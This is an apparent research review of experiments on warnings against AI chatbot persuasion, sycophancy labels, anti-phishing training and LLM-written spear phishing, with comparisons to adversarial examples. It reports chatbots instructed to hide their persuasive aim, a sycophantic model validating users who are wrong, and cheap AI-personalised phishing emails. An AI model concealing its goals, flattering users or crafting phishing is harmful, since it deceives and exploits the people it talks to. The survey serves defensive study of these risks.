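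The resistance has two main explanations. Warned people may argue back, looking for flaws and recalling contrary evidence, or they may trust the source less and discount its messages. Arguing back takes effort and should lead to longer, more critical replies, while distrust lets people dismiss a message with little thought. Researchers can look for this difference in chatbot transcripts, which record what the listener wrote.

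### Labels that identify an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This disclosure does not seem to make the AI less persuasive, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers labelled it as the work of an expert AI model, labelled it as the work of a human policy expert, or gave it no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. It rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a 95 percent interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more.

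In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label in live conversations. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, about one of 60 policies. The researchers gave the model the most effective instructions from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and chose policies on which those instructions had worked well.

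About a third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining that their partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this during the chat. Support rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with one. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to treat any difference of less than 3.7 points as too small to matter, and the results ruled out a difference that large.

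In this experiment people learned nothing new from the label, because 98 to 99 percent of every group knew they had talked to an AI. That can't explain the result of Gallegos and colleagues, since only 31 percent of their unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message, compared with nearly 95 percent of those who saw the AI label. People apparently see little reason to think worse of a good argument when they learn that an AI wrote it.

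Some older experiments found that people rated arguments lower when told an AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments credited to humans. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness dropped after a disclosure, but there was no matching drop in how far opinions moved. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or boredom could also have lowered the ratings.

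### Telling people what the chatbot wants

The remaining third of participants in the British experiment saw the same card with more information. A highlighted box read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would argue for. The card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, and listed the kinds of facts and expert opinions the chatbot would use. Support rose by 6.3 points, half as much as with no disclosure. This fuller disclosure had an estimated protective effect for all 60 policies.

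These participants reported arguing back more in their heads. They also found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but they were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0), so they did not protect themselves by leaving early. The evidence on arguing back is limited because the researchers asked about it after asking for opinions. People who had just reported little change may have assumed they must have been critical.

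The card revealed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which mattered. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies of a much vaguer warning, with 3,208 Americans in total. The warning explained that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. It did not state that any of this would happen in the coming conversation. People's opinions still changed 46 percent less than without a warning.

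In the second study, another group read the same warning and also learned which way the chatbot would try to push them. Their opinions moved 3.5 points less than those of unwarned people, compared with 3.2 points less for people who read only the general warning. The extra information made no detectable difference, but it may have helped a little, because the reported test implies a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

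Warnings may not halve persuasion, although one average suggests they do. Orchinik and Rand averaged the percentage reductions across both kinds of warning and got 48 percent, with an interval from 37 to 60. When they averaged the reductions in points, they got 2.1, which is about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which the opinions of people who weren't warned moved on average. That quarter isn't a proper estimate either, because the 2.1 and 8.4 averages weight the topics and studies differently.

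The true share of the effect that the warning removed could also be higher, because some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. The chatbot nearly always argued against a participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between.

Both teams measured opinions right after the conversation. People who have just read that a chatbot may try to change their minds could report less change to avoid seeming gullible. A survey some weeks later would show whether warned and unwarned people still differed once that pressure had passed.

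### Warnings about bias, tailoring and flattery

A warning can undermine a source without mentioning any attempt to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic claim with ChatGPT. Each participant believed a claim that conflicted with the consensus among mainstream academic economists, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view.

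Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the opposing side of politics. A stronger warning added the possible political ties of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from the opposing party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder warning, which is 23 percent less, and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which is 28 percent less.

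The transcripts suggest that the warning worked more by prompting people to argue back than by making them dismissive. People who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued more than the others, but were no more dismissive. A language model scored arguing and dismissiveness by comparing transcripts in pairs, so those findings, unlike the word counts, depend on its judgement.

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) studied political advertisements tailored to the viewer's personality. In three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, people found the tailored advertisements more persuasive than untailored ones, and a pop-up warning made no meaningful difference to this advantage.

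In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's adviser and disclosed the bank's interest. This failure is more worrying than one involving political opinions, because choosing the worse fund is plainly a mistake.

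Chatbots can also influence people through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no banner, and the others each saw one of three. The first banner identified the chatbot as an AI, the second also warned that it might validate users even when they were wrong, and the third added that such validation had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

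The AI label on its own had no measurable effect. People who saw either of the other two banners trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it less objective. But they remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and they were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the banner. The results are consistent with a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, which is larger than the 0.15 the team set as the smallest effect of interest. Everyone talked to the sycophantic version, so the experiment also couldn't measure how much the flattery influenced people. If it had strengthened their belief that they were right by 0.2 standard deviations, a banner that halved this would have made a difference of only 0.1, which the experiment could easily have missed.

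*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic but not how sycophantic it is. In simulated conversations, this user can still spiral into a false belief. The user quickly detects an extremely sycophantic chatbot, because its replies follow the user's own messages too closely.

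### Does it help to reveal the aim?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosure works when it reveals what a system is trying to do as well as what it is. The table compares their results with the other results.

| Experiment | Participants | What the warning revealed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 Americans, one written message | An AI wrote it | No detectable change |
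| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label | 1,003 British adults in the two groups compared, live chat | The partner is an AI | 13.1 points of persuasion, against 12.6 with no disclosure |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, full disclosure | 1,006 British adults in the two groups compared, live chat | Also its aim, instructions and secrecy | 6.3 points, against 12.6 |
| Orchinik and Rand, general warning | 3,208 Americans in two studies, live chat | AI may try to persuade and may be one-sided | 46 percent less persuasion |
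| Orchinik and Rand, specific warning | 1,216 Americans in the second study | Also which way it would argue | 3.5 points less, against 3.2 for the general warning |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 Americans, live chat | Its training data favours the other party | 23 or 28 percent less persuasion |
| Carrella and colleagues | 666, 432 and 669 people, political advertisements | The advertisement is tailored to the viewer | No meaningful change |
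| Greubel and colleagues | Online experiment, choice of fund | The bank providing the chatbot has an interest | Influence undiminished |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 people, live chat | The chatbot may agree when the user is wrong | Less trust, no reliable change in influence |

Taken alone, the British experiment supports this conclusion well, because everyone used the same chatbot and only the disclosure varied. The American results fit it less well. A general warning had a large effect without stating the chatbot's aim in the coming conversation, and adding the aim made no detectable difference. The warnings about party bias also worked, although they concerned the training data rather than an intention to persuade.

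All the warnings that worked gave people a reason to think that the coming arguments might be one-sided. People can usually tell within a message or two which side a chatbot is arguing for, so a warning that names the side adds little. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot has left out opposing evidence, and someone who suspects it has should change their mind less, even if every fact it gives is true. An AI label doesn't suggest that anything has been left out. A political advertisement is already obviously one-sided, which may be why a pop-up warning added nothing, although it is still odd that people didn't discount the tailoring once they knew about it.

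The bank experiment does not fit this explanation either. Disclosing an interest should make people suspect one-sided advice, but they followed the advice as readily as they did without the disclosure. Perhaps the disclosure was less forceful than the card in the British experiment, or people had no better way to choose between the funds, but there is little evidence for either possibility.

The flattery experiment may differ because people had little reason to argue back. The chatbot told them they had behaved well, whereas the American chatbots in the persuasion experiments mostly argued against what people already believed. In the British experiment, people who initially opposed a policy also argued back more than supporters did. But the full disclosure's effect on arguing back did not differ significantly between the two groups, so even people who agree with a chatbot may become more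 critical when they know its aim.

Distrust alone seems a poor explanation for how warnings reduce persuasion. The flattery banners lowered trust in the chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. In Orchinik and Rand's studies, the warnings reduced persuasion with no significant fall in trust in generative AI, although people may have trusted the particular chatbot less. A company or regulator therefore can't use a fall in trust as proof that a warning protects people.

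### Resistance to true claims

A warning that makes people harder to mislead may also make them harder to correct. In the experiment on party bias, the chatbot had instructions to stay truthful. Among people who saw no warning, 34.4 percent completely gave up the economic claim, compared with 22.1 percent of those who read the stronger warning. If the economists are right that the claim is mistaken, the warning left more people with a false belief.

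Someone who wants to protect a falsehood could therefore warn people against the chatbots that might correct it. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that prominent politicians in both American parties already question whether language models are neutral. People who have heard these accusations may resist a chatbot's corrections, whether or not the accusations are fair.

Labels may also interfere with learning. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), a conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Those told at the start that AI had helped create a message retained 17 percent less of the information and found it less credible. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label had no effect on how accurate people judged a message to be, so a label's effect may depend on the subject or on how the label describes the AI.

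Orchinik and Rand take the fact that trust in generative AI held steady as a sign that their warning was at least partly specific to political persuasion. This is weak evidence that people became more discerning, because the chatbot never argued for something true in one group and something false in another. The warning may only have made people more reluctant to accept anything a chatbot wrote, which signal detection theory calls a change in response criterion. None of the experiments in which a warning worked could distinguish this from an improvement in sensitivity, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

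Suppose a warning reduces the influence of every chatbot by the same proportion r. If misleading conversations do harm M in total and accurate ones do good G, the warning prevents harm rM and loses benefit rG, so it is worthwhile only if M is greater than G, whatever the value of r. A warning shown before every conversation would often not be worthwhile, because most conversations are probably not attempts to mislead. A warning shown only when a chatbot has instructions to persuade is easier to justify, but somebody has to disclose those instructions honestly. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

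### Practice and repeated encounters

McGuire's participants had some practice with the arguments against their beliefs, which a warning does not provide. Game designers have tried to provide such practice through "prebunking", which lets people practise with manipulative techniques before they meet them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI, with a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose between replies, and an AI tutor answers their questions. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and learn how models use emotional appeals and personal information.

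The 274 participants took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means it could, and one helped with a hotel booking while promoting certain hotels. The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42 percent (95 percent interval 4 to 65). The share of people persuaded falls by a smaller percentage than the odds. If a chatbot would have persuaded half of the untrained group, for example, it would have persuaded about 37 percent of the trained group.

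The share of people persuaded fell for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity. The fake-news games had the same problem, as their players also became more doubtful of true items. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity on average ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43.18 against $60.82). This could reflect better judgement, but the averages leave out everyone who refused, and the groups were small.

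People may also learn from a chatbot's own mistakes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. A partner tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. The partner was either a person who earned money by persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Everyone knew the partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

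Persuasion still had a large effect despite that mild warning. People with Claude as a partner answered 88.6 percent of questions correctly when it argued for the right answer and 54.3 percent when it argued for the wrong one. With a human partner, the figures were 85.1 and 64.6 percent. Everybody received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Claude's influence weakened over repeated interactions, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that warnings could also lose their effect if people get used to seeing them. Experience is a poor defence against a persuader that plans ahead. Claude was randomly assigned wrong answers to argue for from the start, which gave people early chances to catch it out. The selfish partner in the trust game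 by Dezfouli and colleagues instead repaid people generously until they had invested more.

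## Phishing training tested with unannounced attacks

In the chatbot experiments, people read the warning moments before the conversation began. Employees who take anti-phishing training may not face an attack until months later, when it arrives among hundreds of ordinary emails. Researchers test this training by sending staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and recording who clicks on the link. A click is a clearer mistake than a changed opinion, although the real damage often comes when someone then types in a password.

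### Ten emails at a hospital

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, for eight months in 2023. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. Staff knew that the organisation ran these tests but not when the next one would arrive. The ten different emails covered subjects such as a traffic ticket or a new vacation policy, and employees received them in different orders.

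The hospital had randomly divided its staff into five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error page with no mention of phishing. In the other four, anyone who clicked went straight to a training page, a method security staff call embedded training. Two of these groups got general advice, and two got advice about the email they had just fallen for. Within each pair, one group had a page to read and the other had questions to answer.

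Averaged over the ten emails, a little under 14 percent of the control group clicked, compared with 12 percent of the trained groups. That difference of 1.7 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small beside the differences between emails. These five show the range:

| Subject of the email | Control group | The four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5 to 2.4% |
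| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0 to 1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7 to 7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4 to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9 to 32.0% |

By the end, 56 percent of staff had clicked at least once, and hundreds of them had avoided seven emails before falling for the eighth. An attacker often needs only one person to click. If each recipient independently has a 1.8 percent chance of clicking, the rate for the least effective of the ten emails, an email to 100 people has an 84 percent chance of getting at least one click.

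The 1.7-point difference is the effect of running the programme, which is smaller than the effect of seeing the training. People in the trained groups saw a training page only after clicking on something. The share of staff who had ever clicked rose from about 10 percent after the first month to 56 percent after the last, so at a typical point perhaps a third of the trained groups had seen any training. If the whole benefit came from those people, their click rate fell by roughly five points. This rough estimate suggests that one weakness of embedded training is that it reaches few people.

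### Ten seconds on the training page

More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24 percent of visits. They were no less likely to finish on later visits than on the first, so boredom with repeated training doesn't explain the low completion rate. By contrast, volunteers in one of the earlier laboratory studies that Ho and colleagues cite spent 15 minutes on their training.

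People who finished a question-and-answer session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than people who received one but didn't finish it. People who finished a page of advice showed no such reduction. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the questions taught people something, but accept that those who chose to finish may already have been more careful.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial at a financial technology company that made the exercises compulsory. About 6,000 employees watched training videos, and another 6,000 watched the videos and then practised on sample emails. Each employee got one simulated phishing email within the next three months. Training had no significant effect on clicks or on reports to the security team. With groups that large, an advantage of two percentage points for the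 exercises would have been hard to miss. This makes it more likely that the San Diego result arose because more careful people completed the training, although the exercises in the two studies differed and these did not come directly after a mistake.

Only 462 people in Rozema and Davis's study had no training, because the company needed nearly everyone trained on time. If about a tenth of people click, the click rate for a group that size has a margin of error of almost three percentage points, so their result is compatible with a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

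UC San Diego Health also requires an annual security course, mostly about attacks like phishing. Employees take it at different times of year, so Ho and colleagues could check whether clicking varied with the time since the course. They found no significant relation. Staff who had taken the course in the previous 30 days did about as well as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Everyone there has to take the course, so the comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit from taking it once, but it suggests that repeating it every year is unlikely to achieve much.

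### Why other studies find larger benefits

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, pooled 69 studies and found that training had a large average benefit of 0.75 standard deviations. The benefit was larger for knowledge, attitudes and the like than for behaviour. For the former it was 1.02, enough to put the average trained person above about 85 percent of untrained people. For behaviour it was 0.36, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.80. Some of the behaviour studies relied on people's own reports, according to a post by one of the researchers on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog.

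The San Diego result fits on the same scale. After allowing for differences between emails and months, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5 percent, an odds ratio of 0.905. A standard conversion gives

$$d \approx -\frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln(0.905) \approx 0.055$$

This lies inside the interval for behaviour and is about a twentieth of the effect on knowledge. People can evidently learn to pass a test about phishing and still click on phishing links.

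Training could protect passwords better than it prevents clicks. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, tested more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Information about phishing and experience of a simulated attack each substantially reduced the share who gave away their password, but combining them brought no further gain. Ho and colleagues counted only clicks, and someone who clicks out of curiosity may still notice that the login page looks wrong.

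Delay explains some of the rest. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which gains on security quizzes disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they disappeared after a month. People score best on a quiz taken straight after the lesson. But delay can't explain everything, because the annual course had no visible effect even in the first 30 days.

Differences in how difficult the emails are can also make training look effective when it isn't. Rozema and Davis rated their emails on a scale from the US standards institute NIST, which considers how many signs of fraud an email contains and how well it fits the recipient's work. Easy emails drew clicks from 7.0 percent of people and hard ones from 15.0 percent. If a company with no control group tested its staff with the vacation email, trained them, and tested them again with the login email, clicks could fall from 31 to 3 percent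 even if the staff had learned nothing, as they would have in San Diego.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training could make people more susceptible to phishing. The team's later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training but also signs of overconfidence. Ho and colleagues point out that the trained employees in that study did no better than others who had only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again. Most of the benefit may come from being reminded that phishing exists, which could make people more cautious without making them better at telling phishing from genuine email. The San Diego trial didn't record how many genuine emails people wrongly ignored, so it can't show whether this is the case.

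### Emails written by language models

All of this training used emails from a template library. Language models can write a different email for each recipient, and two experiments have measured how many people click the links in these emails.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, to four kinds of email. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university.

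| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What recipients expected | Targeted marketing emails | A phishing test at some point in the coming weeks |
| Generic email | 12% | 3.7% (AI) and 4.1% (human) |
| Email aimed at the recipient, written by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| The same, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| The same, written by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |

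With about 25 people in each group, the 54 percent figures have margins of error of about 20 points. The targeted emails clearly beat the generic one, but the evidence that AI matched the human experts is weaker. The recruits had also supplied their field of work and agreed to receive emails based on it, so a stranger's message about their interests was roughly what they expected. The rates would probably be lower among people who had not agreed to receive such emails. Even so, AI had narrowed the gap with humans considerably since *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, the team's 2023 experiment, in which GPT-4's emails drew clicks from up to 44 percent of recipients and human-designed ones from up to 79 percent.

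The German trial is closer to working life. The university told staff about the exercise a week before it began and gave them training material, but didn't tell them the dates. Czybik and colleagues report that personalised AI emails almost tripled the click rate, while the announcement from their institute, BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures slightly overstate the effect of personalisation, because only staff with public information online could receive personalised emails, and most of the generic emails went to staff without any. Among staff with such information, the click rate for generic emails ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent, depending on the group. The average was about 6 percent, so personalisation almost doubled the click rate.

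The human-written emails did much better than the AI's, though only 99 people received them. The AI's emails probably did worse in part because the team used fairly small models that ran on its own computers. The researchers therefore treat 10 percent as a lower bound, and the warning probably reduced the success rate too. Because the AI's emails cost about three cents each, an attacker could accept a lower success rate from them than from human-written ones.

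Everyone at the university had access to the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped against personalised emails. It may have helped against familiar ones. The generic human-written email closely resembled those in two exercises from 2024, which had caught 5.3 and 7.0 percent of staff, and this time 4.1 percent clicked. Holidays and unused accounts may also explain the drop. If the drop came from learning, people were, like the robust classifiers, better protected against the attacks they had practised on than against new ones.

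### One malicious email in a thousand

Simulated attacks are sent regardless of how common real ones are, and real ones are rare in ordinary work. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half. The article estimates that some 15,000 malicious emails could still get through, or one in every 1,000 delivered. At that rate, each of the 23,000 employees would receive an average of about 650 emails a month and a malicious one every six or seven weeks.

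Suppose an employee flags 90 percent of malicious emails and only 5 percent of harmless ones, which would be an excellent performance. The share of flagged emails that are really malicious is

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.90}{0.001\times 0.90 + 0.999\times 0.05} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percent. Out of 100,000 emails, the employee correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 4,995. In a typical month this person would stop to check about 33 emails, and in most months every one of them would turn out to be harmless.

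Few people would keep that up, and the natural response is to become less suspicious. If the employee's sensitivity stays the same but they flag only 0.1 percent of harmless emails, they will catch about 43 percent of the malicious ones. Even then, only about 30 percent of the emails they flag will be malicious.

Rarity also seems to make attacks harder to notice. The security company Kaspersky describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 33 students handled email that was 1, 5 or 20 percent malicious. The students were worse at spotting malicious emails when those emails were rarer. The sample was small, but even the lowest rate tested was ten times the one in this example, so 90 percent is probably too high for real work.

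The same arithmetic applies to a program that checks email. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 genuine ones. Eighteen is far too few to show that it rarely flags genuine emails, because a checker that wrongly flags 5 percent of them would still have a 40 percent chance of getting all 18 right.

An employee who notices a phishing email can protect colleagues by reporting it. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports detected new phishing campaigns quickly, that staff kept reporting over long periods, and that the security team could manage the workload. Rozema and Davis checked, for each email in each training group, whether somebody reported it before anybody clicked. This happened in 36 to 55 percent of cases, and training did not significantly improve the rate. Reports may help less against personalised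 attacks, because the next victim's email can look quite different from the reported one.

### Procedures that work on convincing emails

Some protections work even if nobody notices the attack. A hardware security key, a small device that proves a user's identity to a website, responds only to the address where the user registered it, so an employee fooled by a copy of the login page still can't give the attacker a usable login. A password manager gives weaker protection. It fills in a password only on the correct site, but a determined user can copy the password out by hand. Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money may get more from these tools than from training, though they mention that both tools can be awkward to use.

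Calling back on a known number gives similar protection against fraudulent requests. Suppose a company gets 1,000 emails a year asking it to change a supplier's bank details, and one is fraudulent. The employee from the earlier example would query about 50 genuine requests and miss the fraud one time in ten, or more often if the email was unusually convincing. A rule to call every supplier on the number already in the company's records would require 1,000 calls, but the quality of the email would no longer matter, and the workload wouldn't grow as attackers improved.

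These procedures cover only the actions they were designed for. A security key won't stop someone from opening a harmful attachment or sending money. Czybik and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting what each account can reach, so that one mistake does less damage. People also make exceptions to callback rules. An employee who skips the call because a senior manager seems hurried is relying on their own judgement again, and none of these trials measured how often that happens.

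## How the cases compare, and whether people could withstand a stronger attack

In most robustness tests of a classifier, the attacker has the classifier's parameters. Researchers who tried to mislead people had nothing comparable, and instead developed their attacks on a stand-in for people or used material that had worked on other people. The table compares the main experiments that tried to mislead or influence people. It omits the experiments by Zhou and Firestone and by Dujmović and colleagues, which measured how often people agree with a machine's labels.

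| Experiment | Attacker's access | Search | Limits | Time | What people knew | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten standard networks as stand-ins | Gradient steps against all ten | 32 levels per pixel value | 1/16 second to look, about 2 to answer | Nothing about attacks | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped perturbation |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, cat or truck | Standard networks as stand-ins | Gradient steps | 2 to 16 levels | No limit | A machine would do the same task | Choices 5 to 7 points above chance |
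| Gaziv and colleagues | One robust network as stand-in | PGD | l2 of 30, about 20 levels | 1/5 second to look, no limit to answer | Nothing about attacks | 90% no longer named the original, 60% named the target |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | The network under test as stand-in | White-box search on that network | 8 levels | No limit | All the pictures were attacks | Wrong on 36% of the pictures that fooled the network |
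| Dezfouli and colleagues, two squares | An imitation of past players, plus the player's choices | Reinforcement learning | 25 rewards for each square | A game of many rounds | Apparently nothing about the opponent's aim | 70% of choices went to the target |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | The listener's replies | None, only instructions that had worked before | Typed conversation | About 14 minutes | Not whether the partner was an AI | 12.9 points, falling to 1.9 after some months |
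| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, full disclosure | The listener's replies | None, only instructions that had worked before | Typed conversation | About three messages | The chatbot's aim, method and secrecy | 6.3 points, against 12.6 with no disclosure |
| Ho and colleagues | None | None | One email a month | No limit | Tests would come, but not when | 12% of trained staff clicked, and just under 14% of untrained |
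| Czybik and colleagues | Public information about each recipient | None, but an AI wrote to each person | Email only | No limit | A test would come within weeks | 10.0% clicked, against 3.7% for generic AI emails |

The chatbots in the table followed general instructions, and nobody searched for the emails most likely to get clicks. Those results show how people cope with capable persuaders and fraudsters, but an attack optimised against people would be a harder test.

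### Feedback, noise and memory

In vision, people and robust classifiers seem to differ only in degree. Fooling people took about twice as much change to the image as fooling a second copy of the robust network, and part of that gap may arise because the attacks were designed on an imperfect stand-in for people. The feedback connections in the visual cortex don't necessarily make the difference one of kind. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that any network with feedback that runs for a finite time has an equivalent without feedback that computes the same answers, although the equivalent may be impractically deep. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also argue that feedback may not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks that others had thought required it. A machine could therefore, in principle, have whatever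 protection people get from looking longer.

A clearer difference is that a classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so an attacker can test changes in private. Human perception is noisy and depends on what the person has just seen, as Wichmann and Geirhos note, so trial and error on people is expensive. One of the attacks in AutoAttack uses 5,000 rounds of trial and error on a picture. Detecting that a change has shifted people's choices by two percentage points takes about 2,500 answers, which gives a standard error of one point. Testing 5,000 changes this way would take 12.5 million answers, which at five seconds each and $12 an hour would cost about $208,000 for one picture.

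People also remember, which exposes them to attacks that can't work on a fixed image classifier. In the game with two squares, no single reward was misleading, and the opponent steered players only through the timing of many rewards. Machines that learn as they go are exposed to such attacks too. Dezfouli and colleagues steered the Q-learning algorithm about as far as they steered people. That comparison slightly understates people's vulnerability, because the opponent used against Q-learning trained directly on the algorithm, while the one used against people trained only on an imitation of human players.

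Some of the other results can't be compared at all. A shift of 12.9 points in political opinion has no equivalent in a classifier's accuracy, because the opinion scale has no correct answer. The phishing results seem easier to compare, since both people and programs can be right or wrong about an email, but the tasks differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which caught 97 percent of phishing emails in one test, only had to check emails. The hospital staff, 88 percent of whom didn't click, were doing their jobs, and many may never have opened the email.

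### Why present results may be lower bounds

Let h(δ) be the share of people that a change δ misleads, let S be the set of changes within the budget, and let δ̂ be the change that the attacker found using a stand-in. Then

$$h(\hat\delta)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} h(\delta).$$

The most harmful change within the budget misleads at least as many people as the one the attacker found. This is true however poor the stand-in is, but it doesn't establish how many more people the most harmful change would mislead.

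The gap between weaker and stronger attacks has been very large before. Attacks computed on a robust network changed most of people's answers, while attacks of the same size computed on a standard network barely changed them. Guo and colleagues' attacks on monkeys' neurons also grew stronger within days as they retrained the model that stood in for those neurons.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that people may also have adversarial examples, and that these may be harder to find only because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is still a black box. If that is right, this protection will weaken as data on people gets cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies persuade. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could collect far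 more as a by-product of its business.

A better stand-in would not make every attack much stronger. At an l2 budget of 30, the success rate is already 90 percent, which leaves little room for improvement, and many of those pictures may be invalid. It is unclear whether a better stand-in would have more effect at budgets below about 9, where even the best one so far has had little. Wichmann and Geirhos expect very small changes to keep failing, but no existing stand-in is good enough to settle this.

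For persuasion, the results could be too low or too high. Searching for the most persuasive replies could make the chatbots stronger. But the inequality applies only to people in the same situation as the paid participants, and it does not measure how many people would enter that situation.

### Noticing, stopping, reasoning and asking

The main argument that people could withstand a stronger attack is that they don't have to answer at once. They can notice that something is odd, stop, think it over and ask someone else. An attack on a careful person has to still work after all of this, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one output.

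Resisting an attack depends much on noticing it, and the strongest attacks give people little to notice. When pictures were altered by only 2 levels, participants felt that their choices were arbitrary. In the game with two squares, each reward looked ordinary. People feel confused when their first impression and their reasoning disagree, and this confusion is a useful sign that something is wrong. But they don't get that sign if both go wrong in the same direction, which is likely when the false conclusion is pleasant. This may be why warnings about a flattering chatbot lowered people's trust in it without clearly reducing its influence.

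Few participants in the 2025 chatbot experiments seem to have stopped early, although they were free to. People in the British experiment who had read the full disclosure also stayed and argued, and this seems to have helped.

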